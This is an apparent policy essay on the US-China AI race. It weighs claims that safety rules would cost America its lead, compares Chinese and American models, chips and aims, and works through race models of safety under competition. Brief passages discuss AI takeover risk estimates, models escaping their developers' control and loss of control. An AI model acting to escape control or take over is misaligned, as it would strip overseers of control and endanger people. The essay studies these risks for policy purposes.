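Technology companies were citing competition with China to argue against regulation long before anyone drafted a frontier AI law. Transformer describes a 2018 Senate hearing, held after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, at which Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A year earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had reportedly told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

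Spending to promote this argument has grown considerably. Meta funded American Edge, which ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. In August 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. It raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

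The Transformer article draws on research that its author did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a scholar of AI risk, and two others. In an earlier paper, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that many prominent promoters of the race story stand to benefit from it directly, through their investments or looser regulation. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic.

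All this is good evidence that companies spread the argument and would profit if it succeeded, but much weaker evidence that they do not believe it. Transformer accepts that some of them are sincere. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses tied unfettered AI development to American values and that some senators then made the same connection. But witnesses testify before senators question them, so the order alone does not show that the witnesses persuaded the senators, some of whom may have been hawkish on China for years.

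Companies also use China to argue for government action when it suits them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei cites the danger from China when he calls for tighter chip export controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

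Supporters of safety rules have commercial motives too. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the large American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. The laboratories would profit greatly from a rule that kept those models out of the American market. Since both sides have money at stake, we can't tell from their motives whether a particular rule is a good idea.

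Sacks's opposition to the May draft may have come more from his belief in free markets than from profit or concern about China. Kahn says Sacks thinks any federal regulation will harm American innovation and business, and also sees the race with China as potentially existential. If that is right, Sacks would probably have opposed the draft even if China had no AI industry, and he could use the rivalry to persuade people who do not share his view of regulation.

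### The case for speed

None of this makes the argument wrong. Its best version is serious, and starts from the claim that an authoritarian state leading in AI would itself be a grave danger. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that some authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces, spy on people and spread propaganda. Amodei, who favours far more regulation than Vance does, has warned that China could surpass the United States "economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. A safety rule might work perfectly in American laboratories and still leave the world worse off if it let such a government take the lead.

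American rules also bind only companies under American jurisdiction. If Congress stops an American company from building a dangerous model and a Chinese company builds the same thing six months later, the rule has delayed the danger by six months, but the United States has lost whatever it could have done with a head start. Anthropic's early lead with Mythos, for example, allowed it to hold the model back and help other companies repair the weaknesses the model found. If a hostile government had built such a model first, nobody would have received a warning.

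In June 2026 Sacks put the US lead over China at only six to nine months and said that "every month counts", in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He thought the United States could lose the race if it set up an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve drugs before companies can sell them.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, concede several points to its opponents. A laboratory that takes part in a 90-day review releases its model later than one that does not. The government's testing office might struggle with the workload, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Officials who help choose which companies see a model early can favour some over others, and a voluntary scheme can become the template for a mandatory one. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting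 but acknowledge that reasonable people may disagree.

Sacks says he would accept regulation if there were evidence of a problem, but that there is very little so far. Yet in the same interview he described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", which seems to be evidence of a problem. A larger weakness in his argument is that it applies only to rules that would substantially reduce the US lead. A rule that delayed US developers by a few days would hardly matter, even in a close race.

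### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation does not serve it. Abiri says the "Regulation Sacrifice" depends on three false assumptions: that a lead won by deregulating would last, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that the result is a safer country.

Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears within months. Sacks starts from a similar fact, that the lead is short, but concludes that America cannot delay even a day. Which of them is right depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth. If AI spreads like ordinary software, it is worth little and Abiri is right, but if the first country to reach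 some threshold could keep all others from reaching it, a few months might be worth almost anything. The benchmark figures don't show which of these is true, and a gap in test scores does not translate neatly into months.

Abiri's evidence that good rules help innovation comes largely from environmental law. He cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This is useful evidence against the assumption that every rule slows innovation. But the comparison with AI is limited, because car makers subject to environmental rules did not face a rival who might gain a permanent military advantage from a few months' delay.

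Abiri's security argument is stronger. Deregulation may make it easier for criminals or hostile states to use American models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and in the long run it could leave developers racing to deploy systems they cannot control. A lead over China would not protect anyone from those dangers. But Abiri also needs to show that the rules on offer would reduce them, which is doubtful for laws that mostly require companies to publish plans.

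In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) disputes a cruder version of the China argument, that the United States should not regulate AI until China does. He compares AI with air pollution. Congress had no reason to wait for China before passing the Clean Air Act, because Americans breathe the cleaner air whatever China does. The same reasoning applies to any AI rule that mainly prevents harm within the United States. It applies less to rules against loss of control, because an uncontrolled system built in China could also harm Americans.

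Some argue that American rules would also slow China, because Chinese progress depends closely on the pace of American work (*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*). If Chinese companies learn largely by copying, they have less to copy when American developers slow down. But this effect weakens as Chinese companies get closer to the frontier and make more discoveries of their own.

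### What the rules would cost

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* contains an unusually explicit estimate of the cost. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, looks at the testing and reporting duties in laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He reasons as follows:

1. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. He takes this to be worth a lead of one to two years.
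2. Two non-profit groups that test models, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might need $25 million to do similar work.
3. Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would therefore add about a thousandth to the bill.
4. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1 per cent of training costs.
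5. The next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 per cent.

The total is 1 to 2 per cent. An American company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could now train one about 9.8 times bigger.

Alexander does not convert this into time, but his figures can be used to do so. If a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of *L*, and equal multiples of computing power add equal amounts of time, then a rule that raises costs by a fraction *c* shortens the lead by *L* × log<sub>10</sub>(1 + *c*). If costs rise by 2 per cent, the lead shrinks by less than a hundredth.

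| Change | Share of the lead lost | Time lost from a lead of one to two years |
|---|---|---|
| Costs rise by 2% | 0.9% | 3 to 6 days |
| Costs rise by 10% | 4% | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Costs double | 30% | 4 to 7 months |
| The tenfold advantage falls to twofold | 70% | 8 to 17 months |

The second and third rows reflect Alexander's own worry that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules, in which case the costs could change the outcome of a close race. The result also depends on the price of training. If a frontier model cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same $25 million of testing would be 1 per cent of the training cost, not counting delay.

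The last row is about chips. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. These figures cover chips added in a single year, so the effect on the total stock would take longer to appear. By these projections, selling chips to China would reduce the American lead far more than any safety law then under discussion. Yet Sacks opposed safety rules because of competition with China while working to loosen the export controls.

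Sacks answers the charge of inconsistency by arguing that winning means the world runs on American technology, and that it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to have more reason to build its own. Alexander replies that China will build its own chips whatever America sells it. Even if Sacks is right about chips, he has not shown that safety testing would cause a delay of more than a few days.

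The China argument may be stronger against rules about the use of AI. Alexander thinks that China's best chance lies in applications such as factories and drones, and that Colorado's original law could have discouraged some schools, hospitals and small businesses from adopting AI at all. He cannot quantify that effect, but he takes it more seriously than the cost of testing frontier models. In his view, the China argument has some force against Colorado's law and very little against California's, though federal preemption could override both.

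Safety rules may even help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect their unreleased models from theft, which could make it harder for Chinese spies to steal a model and for a model to escape. Chips that report their location would make smuggling easier to catch.

A compulsory wait could set American developers back substantially, because they cannot recover the time by spending more. Ninety days is between a third and a half of the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks believes America has, and thirty days is between a ninth and a sixth. These shares are upper limits, because the June order concerns release. A developer can still use its new model in-house, and the government's review can overlap with tests the company would have run anyway. The delay would accumulate across models only if waiting to release one held up work on the next. In that case,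 four generations of models with a 90-day wait each would put American developers about a year behind where they would otherwise have been, which is longer than the lead Sacks estimates.

Alexander's estimate doesn't cover the Senate bill that would require a licence before release. How much that bill would slow a company down would depend mainly on how quickly the regulator decided and whether the company could keep building in the meantime.

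## Whether China is racing towards the same goal

If China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, the United States would take a risk by slowing its own developers without a matching Chinese promise. That risk would be much smaller if China mainly wants to use AI in its factories, hospitals and government offices. Evidence of China's aims comes from what it has built, what its officials have written and what its companies say they want.

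### How close Chinese models are

The strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the strongest American models are closed. Analysts therefore often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high as each open-weight model on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

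These figures depend heavily on the date. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so customers could use it 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level. It then trailed only one model on another Artificial Analysis index.

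Other tests show a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, matched the hacking ability of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Opinion can change faster than the measurements do. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported on 20 July that analysts thought Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, could narrow the American lead within weeks. Four days later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model had scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American government assessment, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. One of the tests measures whether a model can turn a known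 software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to, so the private results may be the better guide, although only eight of the benchmarks were private.

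Some Chinese progress may also come from copying through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, cite Anthropic's finding that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company that relied wholly on distillation could get close to the frontier but never lead. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), disputes that account of Moonshot. Moonshot credits its own changes in model design, and its new Kimi model appeared after American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can both copy and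 invent.

These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic held back Mythos for a time, and other American laboratories may have reached a given score well before they released anything. A Chinese company could also have a better model than it has published, in which case the open-weight figures would make China look further behind than it is.

### Computing power and chips

The gap in computing power is far wider. Of the AI computing power chipmakers have delivered worldwide since 2022, 72 per cent went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

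Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to examine one of China's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much heat the cooling units on four buildings could remove, and from that calculated that the computers inside could use 286 megawatts of electricity. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips filled the buildings. The three buildings already running had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a common unit.

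Horinger's estimated capacity is about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's major hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

China's own chip production is smaller still relative to America's. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. On paper, each Huawei chip also has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's total output of computing power comes to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per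 cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

On-paper comparisons of Huawei and Nvidia omit several factors. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking 384 of them into a single fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But Nvidia's more mature software gets more out of the hardware. Huawei's production figures also exclude the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad. A US rule of November 2026 restricts such renting. Imports could quickly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

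China can stay within months of the United States on model quality with much less computing power, partly because once one developer has shown that a method works, others can skip many of the failed experiments. But a shortage of chips still matters after training, because a country with fewer chips could get much less work out of equally good models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. That prediction was too early, but the paper's main point was that America's larger stock of chips would still give it an economic advantage.

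### What the two governments want

American officials have described their aim as victory. The AI Action Plan promises "global dominance", and Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's fear that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, interprets American chip controls as part of a contest over advanced AI more than over chips. However, Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of those controls as a sign that the US government has not always behaved as if it were in a race.

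China's main AI policy puts adoption first. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a policy document on the "AI Plus" initiative, covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The document sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It also sets the goal of entering a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. It sets no date for reaching general intelligence or superintelligence.

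Other official statements have a similar emphasis. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should be self-reliant in AI and focus on applications. That October, the party's proposals for the 2026–2030 plan called on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. This language is competitive, but the stated aim is to lead in using AI.

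The Chinese government has also shown some interest in general intelligence. At a meeting in April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, and to preventing its risks. The Beijing city government issued measures to promote it the following month. A 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. So China wants to lead in AI, but none of these texts presents superintelligence as a prize that only one country can win.

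In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) relays the view of an unnamed AI expert from a leading Chinese university. The expert said that large Chinese companies were pursuing general intelligence, but that the idea was not driving party policy or most investment, which favoured products with immediate uses, such as manufacturing robots. This fits the official documents, but it is one person's opinion, expressed at a meeting to promote cooperation and reported second-hand.

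Public spending also gives little sign of a crash programme. China's national AI investment fund, set up in January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Amazon told investors early in 2026 that it expected capital spending of around $200 billion that year, much of it for AI. But Amazon's money is private, so the comparison is better evidence about the two industries than about the two governments.

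China may also emphasize applications partly out of necessity. A country short of advanced chips has good reason to get the most from the models it already has. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. If the shortage explains much of Beijing's policy, its aims could change with more chips.

A secret programme would not appear in published plans. Rendall and colleagues note that AI development does not yet have the secrecy or the control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. A very large training site would also be hard to hide from satellites, and none of the Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed comes close to Colossus 2. These findings limit what China could be doing now, but they are weaker evidence of what its leaders would like to do.

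### What Chinese companies want

Some of China's leading developers state their ambitions as openly as American developers do. DeepSeek's stated mission is to unravel the mystery of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2023 that the company intended to build it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025. That September, he described AGI as a certainty and a starting point, with superintelligence as the final goal. His roadmap ended with AI that improves itself.

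Wu also had a commercial motive. Alibaba runs China's largest cloud-computing business, and he presented his vision along with a plan to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Talk of superintelligence helps justify that spending, much as it does for AI companies in San Francisco. But it would be unfair to take such statements at face value from American executives and dismiss them from Chinese ones.

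Companies are also building computing clusters large enough for either aim. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is about half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Each chip can do roughly half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the whole cluster would be about as powerful as Horinger is now. DeepSeek could use it to train a far more capable model or to serve millions of customers, and the size of the order does not show which it intends.

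Chinese state media prefer the second interpretation. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) quotes industry experts who present such data centres as part of an "international public good". At the start of the year, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders as playing down the prospect of overtaking the United States.

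Most likely, several Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, while their government mainly wants a stronger economy and an AI industry that does not depend on America. The companies' goal matters for safety because a company can lose control of a system whether or not its government asked for it. The difference also matters for diplomacy, because Beijing would find it easier to give up a goal held by a few companies than one it had adopted as national strategy.

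### The argument that there is no race

Arbel and Tokson argue that the whole idea of an AI race is mistaken. Their argument has five steps:

1. A race has a finish line. The space race had the Moon landing, but AI competition has no equivalent.
2. Without a finish line, one country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. Few people who talk of winning say they want this.
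3. Knowledge leaks. A leader who speeds up shows others what is possible and so pulls them along.
4. Commercial leads are fragile too, because customers can switch easily between models.
5. AI that improves itself would give a lasting lead only if its gains kept compounding. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, which would give competitors time to catch up.

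They conclude that an American lead is worth having but no different in kind from a lead in any other industry, and that the government should therefore weigh AI rules by their costs and benefits, as it does for medicines or cars.

Good evidence supports the third step. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. DeepSeek matched the approach within four months. Raschka's figures also show no sign that the leaders' advantage is growing. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and its successor was 64 days behind.

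However, a constant lag in days can hide a growing gap in ability. If AI progress doubles in speed, a three-month lag represents twice as much progress as before. The fifth step is the most open to doubt, because Arbel and Tokson published their article in May, before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026.

They also concede that some technologies leak slowly, such as the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Leads in that field have lasted for decades. China lacks these machines, which helps to explain why Huawei is so far behind Nvidia. An American lead in chips could therefore last much longer than an American lead in models.

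The argument is hardest to apply to superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson accept that its strategic advantages could be enormous, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that an AI lead resembles any other industrial lead. They answer that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that building one now would be "a race toward a brick wall". This is a strong reason not to race, but countries could still be racing despite it.

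### Rivalry without a finish line

The best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that states compete seriously even where there is no finish line, as they do over naval power. China's leaders have said since at least 2022 that they want "intelligentised" armed forces, and a temporary advantage in AI could decide a war over Taiwan. A country that can run far more AI systems than its rival could also grow faster while the difference lasts, and a richer country can afford a larger army.

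In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo writes that the companies behind China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the military. That is reassuring about the companies' motives, but China's army can still download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else.

The reply therefore shows that the rivalry is real and that the United States has reason to care about its position, but it gives much less support to the idea that safety must be sacrificed for speed. In a competition that lasts decades, a country suffers from each serious accident but has time to recover from a delay of a few weeks. Rivals in a competition with no clear end can also make agreements about its most dangerous parts and keep competing in the rest.

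### How a false belief can start a race

Arbel and Tokson borrow the word "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true because of the actions it inspires. The trust game shows how this can happen. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4 points, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Neither government wants to race if the other holds back.

Let *q* be the probability that one government assigns to the other holding back. Restraint is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, so restraint is the better choice only if *q* is above two thirds. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance that the other is racing will therefore start its own race programme, even if the other has none. The other government sees the new programme, becomes less confident that its rival will hold back, and starts one too, and each can then cite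 the other's programme as proof that it was right.

The numbers are invented, but they show how stories about a decisive lead can push a government to race. If a government thinks the country left behind would be dominated by its rival, and scores that outcome at −10, it will race unless it is more than 92 per cent sure that the other side will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both sides would race even if each knew exactly what the other would do, so correcting a false belief would not stop them.

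Something like this has already happened with chips. Washington restricted sales to China from October 2022, partly out of fear of what China might do with advanced AI, and Beijing put more effort into making its own. Kulacki grants that nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without the restrictions, but some analysts think they sped it up. Huawei's plans then gave Washington a new reason for concern. This is evidence of a spiral over self-sufficiency in chips, which China had wanted for years before 2022, but it does not show that Beijing has adopted superintelligence as a goal. Rendall and colleagues fear that the American story of a race could push Beijing in that direction.

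Reassurance is difficult because each side judges the other by its products. The commentator She Zongming dismisses American companies' calls to slow frontier AI as a pose, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept releasing flagship models. The same commentary celebrates the new Kimi by declaring that "China is back". Americans tell most of the stories about a race to superintelligence, but there is a competitive spirit in China too.

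The belief that China is racing can be true even if it also feeds a race. If Beijing did decide to race, an American government that had dismissed the possibility would be slow to notice. Several signs would be hard to miss, such as a state order to pool scarce chips in one laboratory or a sudden end to the publication of Chinese models. As of early December 2026, anyone could still download the best Chinese model for free, including American competitors. A country seeking sole possession of the technology would be unlikely to allow that, although Moonshot might see less reason to give its work away if it took the lead.

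## Why competing developers spend too little on safety

Each developer pays for its own safety work, but its competitors share the benefit, so each has reason to do less of it than all of them together would want. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much a race can reduce safety and what makes the reduction larger or smaller.

### A race between two teams

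In their model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities matter:

- Capability is how fast a team could go if it took no precautions. It depends on the team's talent, money and other resources, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains.
- Safety runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
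- Enmity is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's level of safety then applies to everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals.

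Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, on which full safety is 1. If two teams are equally careful but one is 0.2 behind in capability, that team can catch up by reducing its safety by 0.2.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has two options:

1. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
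2. It can overtake. To do so it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and since that is also its chance of success, this option is worth about *s* − Δ.

The runner-up stays behind as long as doing so is worth at least as much as overtaking, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader has no reason to take more risk than it needs to stay ahead, so its safety equals its lead divided by enmity. If the lead is at least as large as enmity, the leader can choose total safety.

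With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. A more careful leader would lose because the runner-up would gain by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.6 in the second case, staying behind would be worth 0.3 to the runner-up and overtaking would be worth 0.4.

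With enmity of 0.5, both teams would prefer total safety, because the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4 and the runner-up 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the leader took every precaution, the runner-up could get 0.8 instead of 0.5 by setting its safety just under 0.8 and overtaking. The runner-up is therefore tempted to cut safety, and the leader cuts its own only to avoid being overtaken.

When enmity is 1, the runner-up gets nothing from the leader's success, however safe the leader is, so it gains nothing from a rule that keeps it in second place. Vice President Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" implies an enmity close to 1. A government that believed this would have little interest in safety rules that left its rival ahead.

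The model leaves out a lot. In it, the first AI decides the whole outcome, and every precaution slows development at the same fixed rate. A developer whose customers pay more for a reliable product would lose less by being careful. The percentages are therefore useful mainly for showing the direction of each factor's effect.

### More teams and more information

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. With *n* teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it.

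They also vary what the teams know. When μ is 1, the largest possible difference in capability is worth as much as dropping all precautions, and their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
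| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every case compared, development is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team in that position can expect a small cut in safety to change the winner only occasionally. Once teams know that the race is close, the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the biggest risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

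More teams can even lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the formula gives a 3 per cent chance of disaster for two teams but only 1.3 per cent for five. With more teams, the winner is less likely to be a team with low capability that took large risks.

The result about information is a poor argument for secrecy in AI. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the teams choose only once, so they cannot watch one another and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed over time. It finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

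The finding about the number of competitors has more support. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that when more firms split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. General intelligence then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

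According to both models, mergers could reduce the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging them. Neither model accounts for the downside of having fewer developers control a very powerful technology.

### Whether a lead buys safety

If safety equals the lead divided by enmity, a bigger lead should make a developer more careful. Some people who want the United States to stay ahead make this argument. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that a neck-and-neck race with China would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It says that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

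The argument makes the rivalry a reason for safety work, but it holds only if the leader uses its lead for that work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader always does, because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real company can instead use the time to win customers or extend its lead.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) treats lead time as a resource that developers can use for safety. The most ambitious plan allows ten years of safety work under strong international cooperation. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does the work with limited computing power. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7 per cent to 75 per cent, the highest being for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. These are one researcher's judgements,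 but they illustrate how little a lead reduces risk if developers don't use it for safety. Amodei, who calls for slower development, likewise believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use it to advance alignment.

How much time a developer has for safety work depends on its lead over its nearest competitor, whatever that competitor's nationality. If an American company is six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival but only six weeks ahead of another American company, it can spend only six weeks on extra caution before it loses its lead. Export controls may widen the gap with China, but they don't widen the gap between American companies. A national lead gives developers more time for safety only if something stops American companies from racing one another, and the most obvious candidate is a rule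 that binds them all.

Pursuing a larger lead can also increase a rival's enmity. In the two-team race, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead and the runner-up's enmity. If new export controls increased the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also increased China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. Anthropic argues instead that a large American advantage gives the best prospects for productive talks with China on safety. Determining which effect is stronger requires empirical evidence beyond the formula.

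*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a more hopeful estimate of how much a lead could reduce risk. The group puts the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American work. It expects that using that year wisely would reduce the risk substantially.

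The group also warns that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments. If the companies rush to build superhuman AI, China could steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security might therefore leave the United States further ahead when a lead matters most.

Amodei gives a different reason to doubt that competition must erode safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company's responsible practice earns it a reputation that attracts good staff, which pushes competitors to adopt the practice too. Amodei says that he has seen this happen repeatedly in recruitment, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The mechanism is plausible, and the two-team model leaves it out, but the evidence is a chief executive's account of his own company. He also accepts that being ahead speeds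 up the whole field, that the race to the bottom is "very real", and that the law should limit how fast companies go.

### Why a shared catastrophe does not slow the race

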